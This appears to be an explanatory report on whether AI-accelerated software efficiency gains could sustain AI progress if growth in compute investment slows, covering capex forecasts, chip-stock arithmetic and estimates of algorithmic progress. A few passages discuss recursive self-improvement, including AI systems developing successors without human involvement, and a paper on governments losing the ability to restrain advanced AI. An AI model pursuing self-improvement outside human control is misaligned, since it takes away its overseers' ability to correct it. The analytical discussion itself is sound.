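# Could AI-driven efficiency gains sustain fast AI progress if investment growth slows?

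## What would it mean for efficiency gains to replace investment?

An AI model acquires its abilities in training, when computers adjust the billions of numbers inside it until its outputs fit a very large set of examples. Since about 2010, developers have made models more capable mainly by putting far more computing power, or compute, into training and by finding better methods, which get more capability out of the same compute. The extra compute has cost more every year. Finding better methods also costs money, but developers can then apply them to chips they already have.

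Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates last updated in November 2026, puts the growth for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. No budget can grow several-fold every year indefinitely. When spending growth slows, AI progress may slow too, or it may keep its pace if AI models have by then become good enough at AI research to speed up the search for better methods.

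### What compute does

AI companies use compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), for three purposes. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a released model. Experiment compute goes into what researchers try beforehand, such as trial runs at various scales, tests of new ideas, and models the company never releases. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they answer customers' questions or write code for the company's own researchers.

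AI developers spend most of their research and development compute budget on work other than the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final run's share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% for Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the computing operations than of the spending.

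Inference takes a large and growing share of AI companies' compute spending. Epoch AI estimates, partly from projections shown to investors, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year.

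A slowdown in spending would affect all three uses of compute. The next model would be smaller than it would otherwise have been, and better methods would have to make up the difference. But those methods would also be harder to find, because researchers would have less compute for testing ideas and the company could run fewer AI agents as research assistants. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model an extreme case of this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that experiment compute is the only input to better methods, so slower compute growth holds back progress both directly and by slowing improvements in methods.

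### Software progress and effective compute

Software progress measures how much less training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability as methods improve. If this year's methods need a third as much compute as last year's, software progress is 3x a year. Many researchers call this "algorithmic progress", but the gain can also come from better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs to frontier AI. Software progress covers improvements in algorithms and data that save training compute.

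Software progress includes the change from older language networks to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the filtering of poor text out of training data. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on a broad test of academic knowledge, so the improvement must come from software.

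Researchers combine the two sources of progress in one quantity:

effective compute = software efficiency × training compute

The largest training runs have probably now passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If methods become three times as efficient over a year, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the end of that year achieves what 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have achieved with the old methods. If the developer also uses 4.5 times as much raw compute, effective compute rises by a factor of 3 × 4.5 = 13.5.

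Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Growth of 4.5x a year is 0.65 orders of magnitude and 3x a year is 0.48, for a total of 1.13 orders of magnitude a year. Logarithms are also the natural scale for comparing speeds because, in the simplest picture, which the Epoch AI essay uses to explain the idea, a model's capability rises by the same step each time effective compute grows by a given factor. Software progress "twice as fast" as 3x a year is therefore 9x a year, not 6x. The compute needed for a fixed capability halves about every seven and a half months at 3x a year, and in just under four months at 9x.

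Effective compute is a rough measure, partly because it counts efficiency gains that don't improve the best models. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of its teacher's training compute. By the usual accounting, this is an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, even though it added no capability that the larger model lacked. To replace larger training runs, software progress has to advance the best models, not just reproduce existing capabilities with less compute. The formula also assumes that an efficiency gain is equally large at every size of training run, which is often false.

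### The feedback loop

Capable models can do much of the work of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Better models do more of this work and do it better, which yields better training methods and, in turn, still better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this the core feedback loop and measures its strength by how much a given gain in one generation of models adds to the next.

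Better software can make each AI model a better researcher, and it can reduce the compute each model needs to run, so that the same chips support more copies at once. These effects multiply to increase the research labour that AI can supply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies growth of 10x a year in effective training compute by 2.5x a year in inference compute to get growth of 25x a year in this labour. However, that estimate includes growth from buying new chips, which a slowdown in investment would reduce.

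There is also an economic loop, in which more capable AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop separately. Asking whether efficiency could replace investment means supposing that the economic loop has weakened and examining what the software loop can do with less support from it.

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement". METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, observes that everyone uses the phrase for feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, but that people disagree about what else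 it means. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, for example, apply it to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, reserves it for full automation, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, records that Clark has since distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of the AI companies.

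Recursive self-improvement is used broadly here to mean that AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute more, however strong the effect. Narrower definitions would exclude a feedback loop that still needs people and would die away if left to itself, but such a loop might be strong enough to offset a fall in investment.

The broad meaning also distinguishes full automation from runaway growth, which Good did not. Suppose AI systems do all AI research. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, their growing skill may only just keep up with the growing difficulty, or may fall behind it. Progress could then slow even though research is fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good directly, and add that a shortage of compute or data could have the same effect.

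### Three outcomes

If growth in compute slows, three things could happen to AI progress.

AI progress could also slow. Software would keep improving at its old rate, or at a lower one if researchers had fewer experiments to draw on, and effective compute would grow more slowly than before. AI systems might still help researchers a great deal, but that help would not increase enough to offset the slowdown in investment.

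AI progress could hold its pace if software progress speeds up enough to keep effective compute growing at the old rate. This is what "offset" means in the sections that follow. An offset requires software progress to stay at the faster rate, but not to keep accelerating. It also doesn't require people to stop taking part in research. Favaro and Clark describe a future of compounding efficiency gains in which people still choose the research directions and judge the results, and an offset could happen entirely within that future. They think the evidence points towards it, and they consider a stall unlikely.

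Progress could also keep speeding up on its own. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as when AI systems are enough to accelerate AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. When software alone drives the acceleration, on a fixed stock of chips, it is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

The phrase progress "without limit", often used for this last outcome, can be misleading. Some economic models produce infinite capability at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that such growth is harder to achieve than recent models imply, and that a neglected class of growth paths is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. An acceleration can also be real but temporary. If AI improves only some of the methods that training depends on, the others eventually hold back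 overall progress and the acceleration ends.

An offset therefore requires much less of AI than a software intelligence explosion does. Software progress only has to step up to a higher speed and stay there, while compute and the human workforce may both still be growing. An explosion requires software progress to keep accelerating without growth in either. Evidence against an explosion is therefore not, by itself, evidence against an offset.

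### How large would an offset have to be?

A short calculation gives a sense of scale. It is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast.

Suppose training compute has been growing 4.5x a year and software efficiency 3x a year, so effective compute has been growing 13.5x a year. If growth in compute fell to 1.4x a year, roughly what better chips might provide if spending stopped growing, and software kept improving 3x a year, effective compute would grow only 4.2x a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 55% of the old pace. To restore 13.5x growth, software would have to improve 13.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 9.6x, a year, which is 2.06 times its old rate on the same scale.

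The figure of 1.4x for better chips is slightly low by current evidence. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' computing performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over. These gains reflect chip specifications more than performance in use. The required speed-up stays between 1.9 and 2.1 times across the interval, so the exact figure matters little. A company with a flat budget would also keep adding to its stock of chips for as long as the old ones kept working, so 1.4x represents a fairly severe slowdown.

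The old rate of software progress matters much more. The general formula is:

required speed-up = 1 + log(old compute growth ÷ new compute growth) ÷ log(old software rate)

The faster software was already improving, the smaller compute's share of total progress was, and the less there is for efficiency gains to replace. The Epoch AI essay on software progress gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, compared with the older and widely used estimate of 3x. At 10x, software progress would only need to speed up by a factor of about 1.5.

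| Compute growth before → after | Old software rate | Software rate needed | Speed-up (ratio of logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5x → 1.4x | 3x | 9.6x | 2.1 |
| 4.5x → 1.4x | 10x | 32x | 1.5 |
| 4.5x → 1.4x | 2x | 6.4x | 2.7 |
| 5x → 1.49x | 3x | 10.1x | 2.1 |
| 4.5x → 2.5x | 3x | 5.4x | 1.5 |
| 4.5x → no growth | 3x | 13.5x | 2.4 |

Even if compute stopped growing, software efficiency would need to improve only about 2.4 times as fast as before to keep effective compute on its earlier path.

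This arithmetic assumes that software would keep improving at 3x a year on its own, regardless of how fast compute grows. If slower growth in experiment compute reduced that rate, AI systems would have to make up for the lost software progress as well as the smaller training runs, so they would have to more than double the rate that remained. With that caveat, the later sections use "about twice as fast" as the target that software progress would have to reach and sustain for efficiency gains to replace investment.

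## Is growth in AI investment about to slow?

Spending on AI infrastructure is still growing very fast, but most forecasters expect it to nearly level off around 2028. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure, which covers data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. That was 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year. With SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, the total is up to $828 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026).

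Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion that year, more than three times this year's figure, according to a summary of Financial Times reporting in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Analysts include different companies among the "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centres, so their totals would differ even if they agreed about the outlook. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, counts nine: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives TrendForce's latest forecast. Morgan Stanley's *The long-term opportunity in AI infrastructure stocks* (2026) covers the five largest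 US technology companies. *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, a Reuters story republished by Read, includes a more cautious forecast that the bank UBS made in July. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* describes a November note in which JPMorgan counts AI-related spending more broadly. The investment firm Vanguard collects the analysts' consensus in *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

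| Forecast | Covers | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October 2026 | Nine US and Chinese companies | $957bn (+106%) | Over $1.5tn (+60%) | not given | Telecompaper |
| Morgan Stanley, August 2026 | Five US companies | Nearly $800bn | $1.2tn (about +50%) | $1.4tn (about +17%) | Morgan Stanley |
| UBS, July 2026 | US hyperscalers | $673bn (+76%) | +25% | +6% | Read |
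| JPMorgan, November 2026 | AI-related spending | not given | $1.4tn (nearly double) | Roughly level | Bloomberg |
| Analysts' consensus | Hyperscalers | $777bn | About $1.1tn | About $1.2tn | Vanguard |

Forecasts of growth in 2027 differ widely. The London research firm Entext expects about 25% and JPMorgan nearly 100%. Forecasts for 2028 are much closer together. 文馨 (2026), in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' spending to grow only 12% that year, and that the consultancy Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10%. JPMorgan's strategists think that at some point in late 2027 or early 2028, companies will expect no increase in spending the following quarter.

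Fewer estimates cover later years. The consensus forecast Vanguard reports stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030, but Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* cites one that rises from about $1 trillion in 2026 to about $2 trillion in 2030, or roughly 19% a year.

Analysts have a poor record of forecasting AI investment, and nearly all their errors have been underestimates. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast that eight companies would spend more than $520 billion in 2026. By May 2026, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) put the total at $830 billion, with ByteDance now included. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports that the estimate rose to $886.7 billion in August, and it has since risen to $957 billion.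 Adding ByteDance explains little of the increase, because all four Chinese companies together account for only about a tenth of the total.

Analysts have raised their forecasts for 2027 even more. Barron's compared their initial estimates for Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle with those of August 2026, and found an average increase of 183%. The average revision over the past decade was 33%. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. The UBS forecast of $673 billion for 2026 also looks too low, since it apparently covers the same four companies whose own guidance exceeded $720 billion within weeks.

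This record is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for 2028, but a weaker reason to expect no slowdown, because the companies were able to beat earlier forecasts by drawing on spare cash, and they have now used most of it.

### How much hardware the money buys

Some of the growth in spending reflects higher prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that contract prices for server memory will rise about 270% in 2026, after a 64% rise in the second half of 2025. It projects that memory chips will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

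When TrendForce published those shares in August, it expected total spending to grow 50% in 2027. Out of every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $53 goes to things other than memory. In 2027 that $100 would become $150, but only 32% of it, or $48, would go to things other than memory. Spending on everything except memory would therefore fall by about 9%.

TrendForce has since raised its growth forecast for 2027 to 60%. 聯合新聞網's *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元 AI 伺服器產值年增90%*, a Taiwanese news report, gives the firm's three reasons: more expensive servers, component shortages that raise prices, and suppliers that want payment in advance. None of these adds computing power. The report also includes forecasts that AI server shipments will grow 32% in 2026 and almost 36% in 2027. Each new generation of servers is also more powerful, so computing power grows faster than the number of servers. On these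 forecasts, spending growth slows sharply in 2027, but hardware growth does not. If memory prices later fell, a flat budget could buy more hardware.

### Why spending growth might slow

The companies are running out of their own cash. From January to September 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle took in $542.9 billion from their operations and spent $556.9 billion on capital projects. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) finds that their capital spending had not exceeded their operating cash flow before in data going back to 2011. Capital spending doubled in a year while operating cash flow rose 29%. The companies managed this by raising the share of operating cash flow they invest from about two-thirds to just over 100%, an increase they can't repeat. They have also cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, so further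 cuts would free little more cash.

From here, spending can grow faster than operating cash flow only if lenders and shareholders provide the difference. If capital spending doubled again while cash flow rose another 29%, spending would exceed cash flow by more than $400 billion over the same nine months. For comparison, JPMorgan expects all AI-focused companies to issue $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in all of 2027, up from $368 billion this year. It thinks debt markets are nearing the limit of what they can absorb. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) adds SpaceX to the five companies and forecasts that all six will spend more than they earn in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

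Investors have become less willing to support growth in capital spending. On October 30, after the latest results, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value, although a weak forecast from the chipmaker Intel contributed. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Amazon and Alphabet now depend on outside funding for part of their building. In the third quarter, Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt, and Alphabet raised $29 billion from debt and about $12.4 billion from selling shares.

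The size of the economy sets a more distant limit on spending growth. If the nine companies that TrendForce follows doubled their spending every year, it would pass $15 trillion in 2030, about an eighth of the world's current annual output. Spending therefore can't keep growing at its current rate for more than a few years, even if AI is extremely profitable, unless AI also makes the whole economy grow much faster.

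Electricity is already a constraint. Data centres in North America are waiting for power, and DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) finds that this has left their owners with many unfinished facilities. JPMorgan expects the industry to add 151 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2027 and 2031. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor (Saxena, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, 2026). Late construction can also reduce spending directly. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other firms were late delivering capacity to it.

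Local opposition adds to the delays. A data centre needs permits and a grid connection, and residents who object can delay or block a site. Developers can usually build elsewhere, but they lose time. Morgan Stanley lists permitting, labour shortages and growing political opposition in some US states among the obstacles, but regards them as "more of a speed bump rather than a brick wall". Apollo is more concerned, naming political pushback and higher financing costs as possible triggers for a pullback once growth has already slowed. CNA's *Dell, HPE results to put AI demand to the test* mentions the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections as one reason investors were scrutinising AI spending more closely in November.

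### Lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would probably slow soon, even if investors stayed confident. Returns are so uncertain that nobody will increase spending a thousandfold at once. Investors instead increase it in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and look at the results of each step before paying for the next. Each step also takes longer than the one before, because larger amounts of compute require slower kinds of construction.

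| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

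Together, these estimates imply that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between the decision to build and the finished model. Epoch AI used the example of OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would push the date back to about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect might be only half as large, and that enough upfront spending or unusually quick construction could shorten the delays. For example, xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, instead of the typical one to two years.

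Spending did not slow in 2026. Hyperscaler spending grew 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026, according to figures collected by Vanguard. The companies also committed to more spending before seeing results. By the end of September, Google alone had promised $924 billion in future purchases, as well as $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. JPMorgan's strategists note that most data-centre projects raise their money at the start, so funds raised in 2027 will pay for building in 2028.

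The claim that investors would proceed step by step has therefore held up poorly so far, but the claim about construction has held up better. Companies can pay in advance for a power connection or a chip factory, but it still takes years to build, as the unfinished facilities in North America show. Epoch AI expected investment to slow and growth in compute to slow with it. Investment has not slowed, but growth in compute still could, because so much of this year's spending is going into more expensive memory and unfinished buildings.

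Commitments on this scale also make a sudden stop less likely. Much of the capacity due in 2027 is already funded, so a loss of confidence this winter would mostly affect capacity opening in 2028 and later.

### Flat spending is not flat compute

Each year's capital spending adds new chips to those already running, so the stock of chips keeps growing for years even if purchases stop growing.

Suppose purchases have doubled every year for a long time and the latest year's purchases equal 1 unit. The earlier years add ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, for a total stock of 2 units. If purchases now stay at 1 unit a year, the stock grows to 3, 4 and then 5 units, which is growth of 50%, 33% and 25%.

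Old chips wear out or are no longer worth running, but this matters little at first because companies bought so few of them. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years. New chips also do more computing per dollar than old ones. The last column of the table assumes this improves by 49% a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate.

| Years after purchases level off | Growth of stock, no retirements | Growth of stock, chips retire after six years | Growth of compute, no retirements, chips improve 49% a year |
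|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100% | 100% | 198% |
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 99% |
| 2 | 33% | 32% | 74% |
| 3 | 25% | 23% | 63% |
| 4 | 20% | 16% | 58% |
| 5 | 17% | 9% | 55% |
| 6 | 14% | 0% | 53% |

If spending stops growing but chips keep improving, the stock of compute still nearly doubles in the first year. After six years, almost all of its growth comes from better chips.

Under the consensus forecast, cumulative hyperscaler spending since 2020 grows 65% in 2026, 56% in 2027, 39% in 2028, 26% in 2029 and 22% in 2030. Its growth slows gradually even though annual spending is almost flat after 2027. If a dollar also bought 49% more computing each year, the stock of compute would grow 2.6-fold in 2026, 2.3-fold in 2027, 1.9-fold in 2028 and about 1.6-fold a year by the end of the decade. Memory prices currently make that assumption optimistic, and the total includes a good deal of spending unrelated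 to AI. Even so, a drop to 1.4x growth a year, roughly what better chips alone would provide, looks like a sharper slowdown than most analysts expect before 2030.

AI developers can also keep their largest training runs growing for a while by moving compute from other uses. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this could let leading developers keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another one to two years, even if their total compute grew more slowly. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, so raising the share to 40% would allow a run four times as large with no new chips. But a developer can do this only once, and it leaves less compute for experiments or for serving customers. The effect of slower compute growth on AI capabilities depends partly on which uses developers cut.

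### Can AI pay for its own compute?

Capital spending could keep growing if AI earned enough to pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and spend much of the money on compute, most of it rented from the hyperscalers. The finance professor Jessica Wachter considers worries about AI spending overblown because, she told Barron's, the two developers' revenue growth shows that people are willing to pay. In the October 2026 essay *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July.

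That is a lot of revenue for such young companies, but it is small compared with the investment. If the hyperscalers spend $1.2 trillion every year, their yearly write-offs on old equipment will eventually reach the same amount. To support that spending by themselves, AI services would have to bring in at least $1.2 trillion a year on top of their running costs. If OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue doubled every year from $100 billion in mid-2026, it would reach that level in early 2030. This comparison is crude because the hyperscalers also use their equipment for advertising, search and ordinary cloud services, and many other companies sell AI. But it suggests why lenders and shareholders would have to cover the difference for several more years, and why S&P Global Ratings assumes that revenue growth will speed up in 2028 just as growth in capital spending eases.

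Customer demand looks healthy for now. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in a year, to $46 billion in the third quarter, and Amazon believes it can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large US companies between May and July, and found that 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned a cut. Some chip buyers are more careful. 文馨 reports that Alibaba may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres, and that Tencent is weighing how much more efficiently it could use its AI investment in 2028.

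Efficiency gains could push this loop in either direction. Suppose a new method halves both the compute a task requires and the task's price. Demand for chips then rises if customers buy more than twice as many tasks, and falls if they buy less than twice as many. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when efficiency raises total use of a resource, and Morgan Stanley expects this to happen with AI. Meta will soon provide a test, because it expects to make its AI system Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient over the next year. Usage would have to grow about tenfold to keep the same chips busy. Meta presents the efficiency gain as the way to make Muse profitable, and it has no plan to buy fewer chips.

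The historical evidence favours the Jevons view but is not conclusive. Software has become several times more efficient every year while spending on chips has soared, but models also became far more capable, and customers may have been paying for the added capability. While compute is scarce, efficiency gains mostly let developers serve customers they would otherwise have turned away. If supply caught up with demand, perhaps around 2028, the same gains could leave chips idle.

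Efficiency can also hurt the companies that pay for the chips, even when total use goes up. Chinese start-ups have released models that rival American ones and cost much less to develop. Such competition passes the savings to customers as lower prices, so a developer's revenue can fall while its traffic grows. Morgan Stanley raises the possibility that AI systems might improve their successors with little or no additional compute. Progress could then continue through a slump in investment, but developers would have less reason to buy chips for research, and more of the demand for chips would have to come from paying customers.

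On balance, better AI probably raises spending on compute, because a more capable model can do more work that people will pay for. A developer can apply a better training method within months, but turning extra revenue into compute takes years because power plants, data centres and chip factories have long lead times. Revenue from AI in 2028 would pay for large data centres that open in 2030 or later. Software improvements would therefore have to sustain the pace of AI progress largely without this extra revenue during the first few years of a slowdown.

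## How fast is AI training becoming more efficient?

Published estimates of software progress range from about 2x to 60x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites 2x to 6x, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites 3x to 60x. To offset a fall in compute growth from 4.5x to 1.4x a year, as in the earlier illustration, software progress would have to become 2.7 times as fast if it is now 2x a year, but only 1.3 times as fast if it is now 60x.

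Researchers can't observe software progress directly, so they estimate how much of the improvement in AI models came from extra training compute and attribute the rest to software. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Any error in measuring compute or capability therefore becomes an error in the estimate of software progress. Such errors are hard to avoid because developers often keep their training compute secret and most benchmarks become too easy for the best models within a year or two.

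### Tracking the least compute for a given capability

The simplest method is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute any developer has needed to reach it. A researcher finds the first model at that level, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The researcher plots these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and draws a line through the points. If the first model took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and one released 18 months later took 10<sup>24</sup>, the compute needed fell tenfold over that period, or about 4.6x a year.

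Estimating how fast AI training is becoming more efficient requires a measure of capability that works for both old and new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The paper divides the scale into bands 0.3 units wide and estimates how fast the compute required fell in each. It fell about 10x a year in the median band, but the estimates ranged from 2x to 400x. The estimate was 3x for the band from 0.9 to 1.2 and 400x for the band from 1.2 to 1.5. Efficiency is unlikely to have improved so differently for models of nearly the same ability, so much of that spread is probably noise.

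Aaron Scher used the same method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Scher estimated a separate rate for each capability level. The median is 16x a year, and an average with weights that Scher chose by judgement is about 60x, which means the compute needed for a given capability halves every two months. Scher expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

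Researchers can also measure how much capability has improved at a fixed level of compute, for example by comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, released five years later. In an essay on software progress for Epoch AI's newsletter, the researcher Anson Ho uses other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute would have produced the same gain in test scores as between these two, and gets 2x to 5x a year. Over five years, that compounds to roughly 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

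### Fitting a statistical model

The other main approach is to fit an equation relating capability to compute and time. The widely used figure of 3x a year comes from a 2024 study in which Epoch AI examined how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predict text. Prediction errors fall in a regular way as a model gets larger and learns from more data. To the equation for this pattern, Epoch AI added terms that make each unit of size and data worth more every year, at a constant rate. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is 2.8x a year (1.8x to 5.3x). Epoch AI has since used updated data to widen the range to between 1.5x and 64x.

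Ho and his co-authors used a simpler equation for their main estimate in 2025:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the software. To find k, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that a developer had trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. Within a family, differences in capability should come from compute alone. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for every model and found that it rose 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The yearly efficiency gain is e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6x.

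The capability of the best models was rising about 0.55 units a year in total. On this estimate, slightly more than half of that progress would have continued without growth in training compute, if software gains don't depend on the scale of training.

The estimated rate of efficiency improvement is sensitive to k. A lower k means that compute adds less to capability, so software must account for more of the observed improvement, and matching each gain in capability through compute alone would take a larger increase in compute. LLaMA 2's k of 0.20 gives an efficiency gain of 4x a year, while LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20x. The plausible range across the three model families is 1x to 50x a year.

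Other ways of analysing the same data give very different answers. Estimating k from all models together gives 2.7x to 3.5x a year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so some of the benefit of the software appears to come from compute. Estimating the effects of compute and release date in one regression gives 20x a year, with a 95% interval of 7x to 40x. Compute and software have improved at the same time, so their separate effects are hard to estimate from these data.

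*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers a larger set of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. It relates scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, software improvements common to all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5x a year.

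The detailed results give reason for caution about that figure. They show no further gain after the middle period, which ran from October 2023 to June 2024. For ten major developers alone, the total gain was only about 2.2-fold and was not statistically significant. The analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and account for much of the progress since late 2024.

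### Why the estimates differ

The main reason is a shortage of models with known compute. A line through three or four points can have almost any slope, and an estimate of k from twelve models depends heavily on each model family. Differences between individual models are also large compared with a year of progress. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even after accounting for developer and release period, they found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If software efficiency tripled every year, a 41-fold improvement would take more than three years.

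A model that used an unusually large amount of compute can inflate the estimate if it was the first to reach its capability level. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model at one of Scher's levels, but about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Treating this as a month of software progress would imply a yearly rate of 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 200 million. A better explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic already had more efficient methods than xAI. Scher found that removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, another compute-heavy model, reduced the average from 57x to 44x and left the median at 16x. Unusual starting points explain some of the high average, but not why the median is so far above 3x.

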